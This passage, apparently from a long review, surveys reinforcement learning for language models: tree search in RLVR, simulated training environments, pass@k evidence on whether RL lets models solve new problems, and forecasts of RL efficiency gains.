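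### Why text is hard to search

A tree search over a maths solution usually treats a whole reasoning step, rather than a single token, as a move. From a partial solution, the model writes several possible next steps and continues some of them to a final answer. A program checks the answers, and the search passes the results back up the tree. If one version of a step leads to correct answers more often than another, training can make that version more likely. Ordinary GRPO, by contrast, gives every step in a response the same advantage.

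Text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Three moves in Go allow at most about 47 million sequences, while three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10¹⁵. Searching only continuations to which the model assigns high probability makes the tree manageable, but the search will then rarely find steps that the model is very unlikely to generate.

Half-finished solutions are also hard to judge. Without a reliable value estimate like AlphaZero's, the search has to complete each solution many times and count the successes. If one step leads to the right answer 50% of the time and another 60%, separating them by two standard errors takes about 200 completions from each. At 10,000 tokens per completion, this one comparison takes four million tokens.

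DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 describes a failed attempt to use search in training the model, which ran into both problems. The team had the model mark off its reasoning steps, searched for answers using a pretrained value model, then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. They limited the number of continuations at each step to control the size of the search tree, but this could trap the search among mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide each step, which made AlphaGo's cycle of improvement difficult to reproduce. DeepSeek concluded that search could still help a model answer questions after training.

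Other researchers have used search to prepare training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use tree search to find good solutions and then train a language model or reward model on them, sometimes over several rounds. The searches are smaller than in games. For agents, the survey lists 20 to 50 rollouts as typical, while AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move.

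### AlphaProof and exact feedback

Search works better when a program can check each step. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A prover writes instructions called tactics one at a time, and Lean either rejects each tactic or returns the statements that remain to be proved. Lean therefore provides exact transitions and a definite result, as the rules of Go do.

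The search is still difficult because the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the prover has to sample likely ones from a language model. In addition, if a tactic splits a theorem into three cases, the prover must prove all three, whereas a Go program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, an agent modelled on AlphaZero that learns from Lean's feedback. According to Nature Asia (2025), it practised on 80 million formal statements produced by automatically translating mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. The result shows that an AlphaZero-style system can work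 in mathematics, but not how much of its success came from search rather than from the practice problems or Lean's exact checking.

### Tree search inside RLVR

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (*DeepSearch*, 2025) added tree search to RLVR for ordinary written maths, where a program checks only the final answer. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained with 3,000 steps of RL, and searched only on problems it solved less than 25% of the time. They stored correct solutions so later rounds could reuse them without another search.

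DeepSearch has no learned value model. If the search finds a correct solution, the steps leading to it gain value, and later steps gain more. In a 20-step solution, one success adds 1 to the value of the last step, 0.5 to the tenth and 0.1 to the first. If every attempt fails, DeepSearch picks the wrong solution in which the model was most confident and lowers the value of its steps. It then expands the most promising unfinished branch in the whole tree. Training uses a variant of GRPO in which each step has its own advantage.

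The table compares DeepSearch with further training of the same starting model by DAPO, the GRPO variant. Scores are averages on six maths tests.

| Further training | Updates | Responses used for training | GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO | 325 | 666,000 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a penalty for drifting | 785 | 1.6 million | 789 | 62.08% |
| The same, for longer | 1,875 | 3.8 million | 1,883 | 62.02% |
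| DeepSearch | 50 | 102,000 | 330 | 62.95% |

With almost equal computation, DeepSearch scored 1.17 points higher than DAPO. It appears to have used 6.5 times fewer samples, but both methods' sample totals equal exactly 2,048 responses per update, so they probably leave out text that the search generated and discarded. DeepSearch needed fewer updates, but each one took about 6.6 times as many GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold efficiency gain by comparing DeepSearch's 330 GPU-hours with the 24,000 that produced its starting model, but the 330 were in addition to the 24,000.

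The benefit depended heavily on the details of the search method. A plain version of the search lowered the score below its starting point, to 60.27%. When the full version learned from a randomly chosen wrong solution instead of the most confident one, it scored 62.09%, about the same as the longer DAPO runs. Search can therefore improve RLVR at equal computation, but the gain was about one point on one small model, much smaller than the advantage search gave AlphaGo Zero.

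### Practising in a simulated environment

A learned simulator can replace some of an agent's real interactions, as in SimPLe and Dreamer. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, which uses a language model to simulate websites and household tasks. The simulator takes the agent's action and the history, retrieves similar past transitions, reasons about what should happen, then generates the next state and the reward. It represents a web page as a short list of elements, which takes far fewer tokens than the page's full code. It also generates harder variations of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

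The table shows success rates for a Llama-3.1-8B agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and WebArena is a set of realistic websites.

| Training | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

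Across three agent models and two RL methods, the combined approach beat training in the real environment in 15 of 18 comparisons and lost the other three by at most 1.2 points. It used a sixteenth as many real transitions during RL, but that figure excludes the recorded transitions used to train the simulator. If there were 20,000 of those, the total would be 25,000, about a third of the number used when training in the real environment. The recorded transitions came from existing public datasets, so they may have taken little effort to obtain.

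Some of the benefit also came from better practice tasks. Without the task generator, the agent trained in DreamGym scored 57.3% on WebShop, well below the 65.0% scored by the agent trained on real interactions. Success rates on WebArena are still low in absolute terms. The paper's text puts them above 30%, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in DreamGym.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a much larger simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. The team's aim was to create situations that real environments rarely produce, such as intermittent errors or incomplete results, and it states that the simulator's purpose is "Not for Cost Reduction".

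On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, training in the simulator improved an agent's score only when the simulator was given instructions that described the hidden state of the environment and specified which difficulties to introduce. The score rose from 32.4% to 36.1% with these instructions but fell to 31.5% without them. In another test, a general-purpose model used as the simulator produced almost no improvement, while the specially trained one raised scores by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks.

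The team also compared training on simulated and live web search over the first 60 steps. On a test of collecting facts from many pages, the agent trained with the simulator reached 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for the one trained on a live search engine. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open more pages. Its page-reading requests rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while the other agent's fell to 1.5. The advantage came from the harder training task, which a developer might also create by editing a real search engine's results.

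### When a simulator is worth its cost

A language model that simulates a web page has to generate the page token by token, which may cost more than loading the real one. Let e be the cost of a real reply, m the cost of a simulated one, F the cost of building the simulator and M the number of real replies it replaces. If simulated replies are equally useful for training, the simulator saves money when

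e > m + F/M

Suppose generating each of the agent's actions takes 1 unit, simulating a reply takes 2 units, and building the simulator takes 50,000. Training requires either 80,000 real steps, or 75,000 simulated steps and 5,000 real ones.

| Cost of a real reply | Total with real steps only | Total with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88,000 | 280,500 |
| 2 | 240,000 | 290,000 |
| 20 | 1,680,000 | 380,000 |

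The simulator saves real interactions in every row, but it reduces the total cost only when a real reply costs more than about 2.7 units, which happens only in the last row. A terminal command that finishes in a fraction of a second belongs in the first row, so it is better to run it than to simulate it. Slow websites, laboratory equipment and systems that are hard to reset are more likely to belong in the last row. A simulator also helps when mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting a customer's records.

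DreamGym's results fit this pattern. On WebArena, which is slow to run and lacks a reliable way to reset its websites, Chen and colleagues report that simulation reduced training effort, including GPU-hours and the time needed to collect rollouts, to between a third and a fifth. Qwen's simulator is less likely to reduce training effort. It uses 17 billion parameters for each token, nearly six times as many as the agent it trained, and reasons at length before each reply. If the agent writes 500 tokens per turn and the simulator writes 1,500, the simulator accounts for about 94% of the computation used for generation.

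Simulated replies may also teach less because they are often wrong. The Qwen Team scored simulators out of 100 by comparing their predictions with real replies. The best average was 58.7, and the best score for web search was 37.8, because search results depend on facts that keep changing. The team avoided this problem in its search training by inventing fictional worlds, where the simulator's facts couldn't contradict real ones and the agent couldn't answer from memory.

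*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used RL to improve the simulator itself, rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for accurate predictions. In text games, this raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 63.2%. But when an action changed the game's state, the model predicted the result correctly only 33.8% of the time. If errors are independent, it would correctly predict three such changes in a row about 4% of the time.

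RLVR-World also tested planning. A language model proposed several actions on a website, the world model predicted the result of each, and another model picked the best. The agent succeeded on 14.3% of tasks, up from 12.1% when the world model had learned only by imitation. This planning resembles one step of MuZero's search, except that the agent didn't train on the results. The planning improved the agent's choices but didn't reduce the experience needed to train it.

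### Learning from the environment's replies

EfficientZero's largest improvement came from training its network to predict what would happen next. A language-model agent can get a similar benefit without a separate simulator, because its rollouts already contain the environment's responses. Standard GRPO uses those responses as context for later actions but doesn't train the model to predict them.

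Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added this prediction to the training of agents that type terminal commands. The total loss is

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env

where L_env measures how badly the model predicts the terminal's output and λ is 0.05. The model already processes those tokens during training, so the method needs no extra rollouts and very little extra computation. It also allows the model to learn from failed attempts, which matters because often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded.

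With an 8-billion-parameter model, ECHO matched GRPO's best results in 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer steps. Both methods used the same number of rollouts per step, so sample efficiency improved by the same factor, or 0.6 to 1.2 doublings. On 100 tasks held out from training, ECHO's final success rate was 63.7%, against 54.9% for GRPO. On the much harder TerminalBench-2.0, the rate rose from 2.7% to 5.2%, a difference of only about two tasks out of 89. A larger model reached a higher final score but, according to Wolfe's *Agentic World Models*, no sooner.

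*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which teaches prediction in a separate stage before ordinary RL. The agent first explores the real environment, then practises predicting the environment's reply to each action. It earns a reward if its prediction is close in meaning to the real reply, as measured by a separate language model. Adding this stage raised the final success rate from 81.0% to 87.9% on ALFWorld and from 38.0% to 43.7% on a customer-service benchmark. These results don't show that RWML needs fewer samples, because they measure final scores and the extra stage requires its own real rollouts.

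Predicting exact wording in that separate stage gave 80.4% on ALFWorld, no better than RL alone. ECHO also predicts exact wording, but during RL, using data from the current policy and a small weight on the prediction loss. The weight matters because at 0.2, some ECHO runs collapsed into issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict.

Memorisation limits how long this kind of training helps. Wolfe describes a later study that applied ECHO's method to programming in Forth, a little-used language, and to web research. In Forth, the model learned faster than with RL alone, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps, probably from overfitting. In web research, the model showed signs of overfitting after a single pass through the training tasks. Learning to predict the text of one web page helps little with predicting the next, whereas program output follows rules that carry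 over to new programs.

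## 2025–2026: Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not

AlphaGo Zero used search to find moves that its network would rarely have chosen, and training then made the network choose them routinely. Most RL on language models has no such search and rewards answers the model already produces, so researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model to solve anything new.

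### The pass@k test

One way to find out is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k, or chance of at least one success in k attempts, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of problem. The base model solves the first kind 30% of the time and the second kind 2% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 90%, but the trained model almost never uses the approach that worked on the second kind, so its success rate there falls to 0.01%.

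| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

RL has nearly tripled the score for a single attempt but halved the share of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts. If the success rate on the second kind of problem had stayed at 2% per attempt, the two models would have tied at 256 attempts, and RL would have made existing abilities more reliable without adding or removing any. RL has enabled a model to solve problems its base model could not only if the trained model still scores higher when both get many attempts (large k).

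A test of whether the base model could find a solution has to use a realistic number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem, as would random typing.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The maths models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models solved more on every maths benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

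With more attempts, a maths model is also more likely to reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The team therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

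In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Switching between six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, made little difference. On new problems of the same type, pass@1 after RL was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, so even if the base model sets a ceiling, these algorithms ended far below it. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, raised pass@k at every k.

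Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can do. Their comparison shows that these particular runs did not enable the models to solve problems the base models couldn't. It can't show whether longer runs would, and they leave that question open. They also argue that the base model already assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's reasoning, but the evidence for this comes from just two problems.

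### Entropy collapse

Coverage can shrink because the policy becomes less likely to sample alternatives during RL. Each success raises the probability of the approach that produced it, so the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choices usually falls.

Suppose a model starts 70% of its geometry solutions with algebra and 30% with a diagram. Algebra works slightly more often, so training raises algebra's share to 99%. The entropy of this choice falls from 0.88 bits to 0.08, and the chance that a group of 16 responses includes a diagram falls from 99.7% to 15%. GRPO can't reward an approach that no response uses, so the model may never learn which problems need a diagram.

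*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that when a model writes text, all the randomness has to come from the policy. By contrast, an Atari game that sometimes repeats an action pushes the player into new situations by chance.

Lost randomness only partly explains why the RL-trained model's pass@k is lower than the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a penalty during training for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Drawing 32 responses per problem during training instead of eight helped a little.

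PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding a token once its probability has risen by about 20% in an update. A token with a probability of 60% can therefore reach 72% in one update, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%. A remedy called Clip-Higher raises this limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow faster.

### Longer training and the counting of new problems

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tested how far RL could improve a model with longer training and more varied tasks. The second version, ProRL v2, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on five types of task, using Clip-Higher. It also periodically replaced the reference copy of the model, so that the drift penalty kept the policy close to a recent version instead of the starting model. NVIDIA reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on maths, programming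 and reasoning puzzles. Because ProRL changed the training length, tasks and algorithm together, we can't tell from its results which of these changes produced the gains.

A controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives clearer evidence that RL can extend what a model is able to solve. It used problems at five levels of difficulty and kept 80 of them out of training. On the harder levels, the pretrained model almost never produced a complete solution, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model reliably found one within 16. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers improved it faster at first but then levelled off. RL overtook this method only later, so a shorter experiment would have missed RL's advantage.

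Results on ordinary test problems are closer to those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved each one within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, so it leaves little room for new abilities to show.

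*What Outcome RL Buys* finds that, on harder problems, much of the apparent gain from RL comes from finishing the solution. A base model that runs out of tokens halfway through gets the same score as one that cannot solve the problem. The net share of problems that RL added ranged from −0.6% to 1.8% on 671 difficult physics problems and from −0.2% to 2.1% on 276 competition maths problems. The study finds only three robust wins for ProRL v2.

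The loss of coverage is not always large. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares four GRPO-trained models with their base models on 3,000 problems. At 256 attempts, the scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and no crossover up to that point was statistically reliable. But the same paper also gave a ProRL model the opening of a correct solution to each of nine problems that the base model had solved and the ProRL model persistently failed. Even with this help, the ProRL model never reached the answer on five of the nine within the 4,096-token limit.

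Small samples can make a model seem to have gained a new ability. If a model fails 16 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. After 64 failures the upper limit is 4.6%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that neither the base model nor the RL-trained model solved in 16 attempts. A third variant, RL-REPLACE, solved each at least once, with an accuracy of 9.4%. The paper had selected the problems because this variant solved them, and with 256 attempts its accuracy fell to 3.6%. The controlled experiment's 1,024 attempts are therefore much better evidence of a real gap than 16 or 32 would be.

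### Why easy problems take the gains

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, shows that a model's average score can rise while most of the hardest questions remain unsolved. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's average score on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME competition rose steadily during RL. Noukhovitch grouped the questions by how the model had done on them before training. It had solved none of the hard questions in 32 attempts at each, and its average success rates on the medium and easy ones were 3.8% and 22.7%. By the end of training, its success rate on the easy questions had risen dramatically, but it still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard ones.

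Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will be given more. To counter it, the paper proposes Never Give Up, a training method for language models that shares its name with DeepMind's 2020 Atari agent, and applies it to maths and code.

Some of the effect follows from the objective. Suppose the success rate p is a logistic function of the model's skill at a problem. The slope of that function, p(1 − p), then roughly measures how strongly training pushes on the problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which evens out the push somewhat. Maximising log p rather than p multiplies the original push, p(1 − p), by 1/p.

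| Starting success rate | Plain reward | GRPO | Logarithm of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 0.175 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 3.8% | 0.037 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The easy problem gets about 176 times as strong a push as the one in the last row with the plain reward, and about 13 times as strong with GRPO. These figures are averages over unlimited samples. In a real run, no weighting helps until the model has produced at least one correct answer.

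*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that learning to solve some training problems makes the model worse at others, until the model concentrates on a smaller set. Neither clipping nor a drift penalty prevented this. Training on problems the model was unlikely to solve improved coverage.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Training on hard problems raised pass@128, although the model improved little on the hard problems themselves, while training on easy problems lowered it. But after long training on hard problems, the model lost some of its ability to solve easy ones and pass@1 fell. A developer may therefore have to give up some reliability to gain coverage.

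Hard problems may also need more practice than a mixed dataset provides. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes sudden improvement on hard programming problems after hundreds or thousands of training steps per problem. If a run draws 256 problems per step from a set of 10,000, each problem comes up about once every 39 steps. A problem that must be drawn 1,000 times would take about 39,000 steps, far more than ProRL used.

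### Which remedies from games carry over

Novelty bonuses are the standard remedy on Atari. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists intrinsic motivation, the general term for such bonuses, among the ways language models can explore. Entropy bonuses are simpler and reward randomness whether or not it leads to anything new. *POPE* (2026) finds that entropy bonuses, looser clipping and training directly for pass@k did not enable models to solve hard problems. Clip-Higher may preserve variety, but it could have the same limitation because variety alone rarely produces a first success.

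Starting from promising partial solutions, as both Go-Explore and Salimans and Chen's method did on Atari, has worked better. *QuestA* (2025) similarly adds part of a solution to the question. The paper also gives a proof of why this can help. At a success rate of one in a million, there is a 37% chance that a million attempts will all fail. If the hint raises the rate to one in 1,000, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success.

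QuestA needs a written solution to supply its hints, and POPE also relies on privileged guidance during training. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the model generate its own hints. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) changes the form of the question, for example by turning an open-ended problem into multiple choice. The model solved none of the hard problems in 64 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made little or no progress on them. The model did better on the new versions, and training on its correct answers to them also improved its performance on the original questions.

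The largest measured gains come from agents that take many steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) introduces a tree-based method, TriGRPO, and tests it on tasks grouped by the model's success rate before training. On tasks with no success in 64 attempts, TriGRPO reached 70.6% after 120 steps, compared with 34.4% for GRPO. On tasks the model had rarely solved, it reached 65.5% after 40 steps, compared with 23.0% for GRPO. The two methods tied at 94.1% on the easiest tasks.

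GRPO's 34.4% shows that ordinary RL can make progress on tasks the model had never solved in testing, whereas Noukhovitch's hard AIME questions mostly stayed unsolved. One possible reason is that agent tasks share more skills than AIME questions do, so practice on the easier ones helps with the rest.

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets agents retry using experience from their earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 63.5% to 97.8%, a gain of 34.3 points. Two other methods gained 10.8 and 16.3 points from the same extra attempts. These gains measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes and don't show that it needed fewer samples to train.

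Agent57's mix of exploration levels has the weakest support. A language-model version might sample some responses to each problem at a low temperature and others at a high one, then train on all of them. The temperature test by Yue and colleagues suggests that this alone would recover only a little coverage, though they changed the temperature only after training.

### How firm the ceiling is

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a practical limit on what models learn to solve through a common form of RL, in which they practise a mixed set of problems and are rewarded only for the final answer. This training mostly makes a model more reliable, and it adds or removes a few per cent of the problems the model can solve. The limit depends on how the model is trained. With hints, easier versions of a problem or longer training on related tasks, models have used RL to learn to solve problems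 they had failed dozens or even a thousand times.

When a task has many steps, making each step more reliable can also let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. If a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model completes the proof about once in 87 attempts, even though RL has taught it no new kind of step.

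In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so their base models' training data cannot have contained the finished proofs. RL explains only part of this success. The leading systems start from much stronger base models than the small ones in the pass@k studies, and they can use far more computation on each problem. Automatic proof checking also makes rare successes useful, because even if a model writes a valid proof only once in 100,000 attempts, a checker can find it. We therefore can't tell from the proofs alone whether RL gave the systems new methods or made rare successes common enough to find.

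## How fast language-model reinforcement learning is improving, and what the game record predicts

Dorner could measure progress in games because the benchmarks stayed the same and papers included full training curves. Language-model developers publish much less. Epoch AI, in a newsletter on software progress, finds too little public data on the computation used in post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) to establish a reliable trend.

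Results from individual methods give some idea of how fast language-model reinforcement learning is improving. Training agents to predict terminal output reduced the steps they needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, a replay buffer cut computation by up to 40%, and a critic cut it by almost three-quarters at small batch sizes. A developer who found one lasting twofold efficiency gain a year would match the pace of improvement on Atari. But these results come from different models and baselines, so we can't multiply them or place them on one timeline.

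### Ceilings and efficiency in ScaleRL

The largest public study of how RL methods for language models compare is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

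R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the method would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A method can therefore be better because it has a higher ceiling or because it approaches its ceiling with less computation.

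The team combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. The table gives some of the fitted values. The last column follows from the formula.

| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| Longer responses | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 36,000 |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 40,000 |
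| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 16,000 |

Longer responses and larger batches raise the ceiling by 3.5 points but make training much slower. The more efficient method depends on the target score, as it did in Dorner's data. The standard settings reach modest scores with less computation, but they would not reach 63% with any amount of it.

Khatri and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a basic version of GRPO, and the resulting recipes differed most in their ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the generating and training software, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's loss function with CISPO, which caps the importance ratios, also raised it by a large margin.

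These gains overlap, however. When the team removed one technique at a time from the full ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling changed by no more than the 2-point margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. The versions differed mainly in efficiency. For example, the curve was steeper with CISPO (B = 2.01) than with DAPO's loss (B = 1.77). If both versions needed the same computation to reach half of the gain, the CISPO version would need about 14% less to reach 90% of it.

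A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run also closely predicted the next 50,000. The choice of formula mattered, because a power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual score of 100%, while the run levelled off near 65%.

ScaleRL is weaker evidence about the rate of progress. Khatri and colleagues wanted to know which recipe scales best, so they did not track how much training a fixed score required from year to year. They also measured GPU-hours instead of samples. One of their larger efficiency gains came from PipelineRL, which keeps processors from sitting idle and so saves GPU-hours even if the model needs just as many responses.

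### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much RL computation to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference, the computation a model uses to answer questions. The estimate comes from two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. As Epoch AI describes them, 100 times as much RL raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about four tenfold increases in computation instead of two. Charts for later OpenAI models were broadly consistent with this.

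The result is very sensitive to the slope. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300 instead of 10,000.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes from enabling models to make good use of longer answers. But it argues that there is too little data for a firm estimate, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis and the charts contain few points. It also notes that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's whole RL curve became twice as steep, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. The comparison probably overstates ScaleRL's advantage, because the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Both runs were also far smaller than OpenAI's.

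Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL at first, because it was a small part of the total cost. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run was also small, taking 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ten times as much RL would have raised the total computation by about a third, but another tenfold increase would then have more than tripled it. Developers who reach that point have a strong reason to make RL more efficient, much as MEME's developers did after Agent57.

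Ord's estimate concerns how much a model improves as developers spend more on a given method. It doesn't measure how quickly the methods improve, so RL could scale poorly and still become twice as efficient every year. But poor scaling makes each efficiency gain less valuable. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in spending, doubling RL's efficiency adds only about 5 points on AIME.

### Cheaper training without fewer samples

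The cost of RL can also fall for reasons absent from Dorner's data. In *PocketRL*, Du (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in less than eight hours on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. The training cost $4.71, less than 9% of the cost for comparable models.

PocketRL saves memory by compressing each layer's gradient and the optimiser's records, and by storing the weights as 16-bit numbers with an extra half-byte each to preserve small updates that rounding would erase. This reduces memory use by 84%, so the job fits on a much cheaper card. For a 27-billion-parameter model, one training step cost over 77% less than with similar software.

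Neither change reduces the number of responses the model needs, but both could speed up research indirectly, because someone with a fixed budget can now run many more experiments.

### Projecting the game record forward

A doubling time of d months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. Applied to Dorner's doubling times, which track the fewest samples needed for a fixed score, this gives:

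| Record | Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, full range | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 times | 4–12 times |
| Atari, average | 13 months | 1.9 times | 6.8 times |
| State-based control, full range | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3 times | 2.8–150 times |

If RL on language models improved as fast as RL on Atari, a run that takes 5 million responses today would take about 400,000 to 1.25 million in three years, with the same base model and target score. The rate of improvement on simulated robots gives a three-year range too wide to be of much use.

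There are several reasons to adjust these figures. Language models have benefited less from replay, which lowers the forecast for samples. It lowers the forecast for computation even more, because reusing responses saves only the computation needed to generate them. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes over 70% of the time in RL, and more for agents. If generation takes 70%, using 4 to 12 times fewer responses with the same number of updates would reduce training computation by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.8 after three years, or 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Methods that also need fewer updates would save more.

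Planning has helped language models less than it helped game-playing agents, which also lowers the forecast. EfficientZero made the biggest single advance on Atari 100k by searching with a learned model, but tree search has so far added about a point to a small language model's maths scores. Formal proofs and, to some extent, agents that use tools are exceptions.

Pretraining is a reason to forecast slower progress for a fixed base model, because it has already supplied some of the easiest gains, but faster progress if each year's methods start from that year's base model. Changing the base model can make a large difference. In the ScaleRL study, Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL computation. At the average rate of progress on Atari, a sixfold gain would take nearly three years.

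Retuning is no reason to lower the forecast, because Dorner's Atari figures exclude the retuned low-data systems. RL on language models is young enough that similar one-off gains may still be available. These could make progress over the next year or two faster than the long-run rate, which may justify a higher forecast. For example, a change in number format raised the performance ceiling by 9 points, and ScaleRL consists entirely of existing techniques.

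For a fixed base model, the case for slower progress than on Atari seems stronger than the case for faster progress. A reasonable guess is that sample efficiency will double every 13 to 24 months, where 13 months is the average for Atari and 24 months is the slowest rate for simulated robots. It would then improve by 1.4 to 1.9 times a year, or about three to seven times in three years. This range is a judgement, not a measured trend in language models, and it assumes that research continues at its historical pace.

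### Training efficiency in language models as a whole

A forecaster could instead start from the efficiency of language-model training in general, which many people estimate improves three- to fourfold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement between these estimates is misleading because they measure different things. Epoch AI's older estimate, a doubling every eight months, is for pretraining. An estimate of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to include better use of hardware. A third estimate is that the cost of running models falls about threefold a year, largely because small models learn from the outputs of larger ones.

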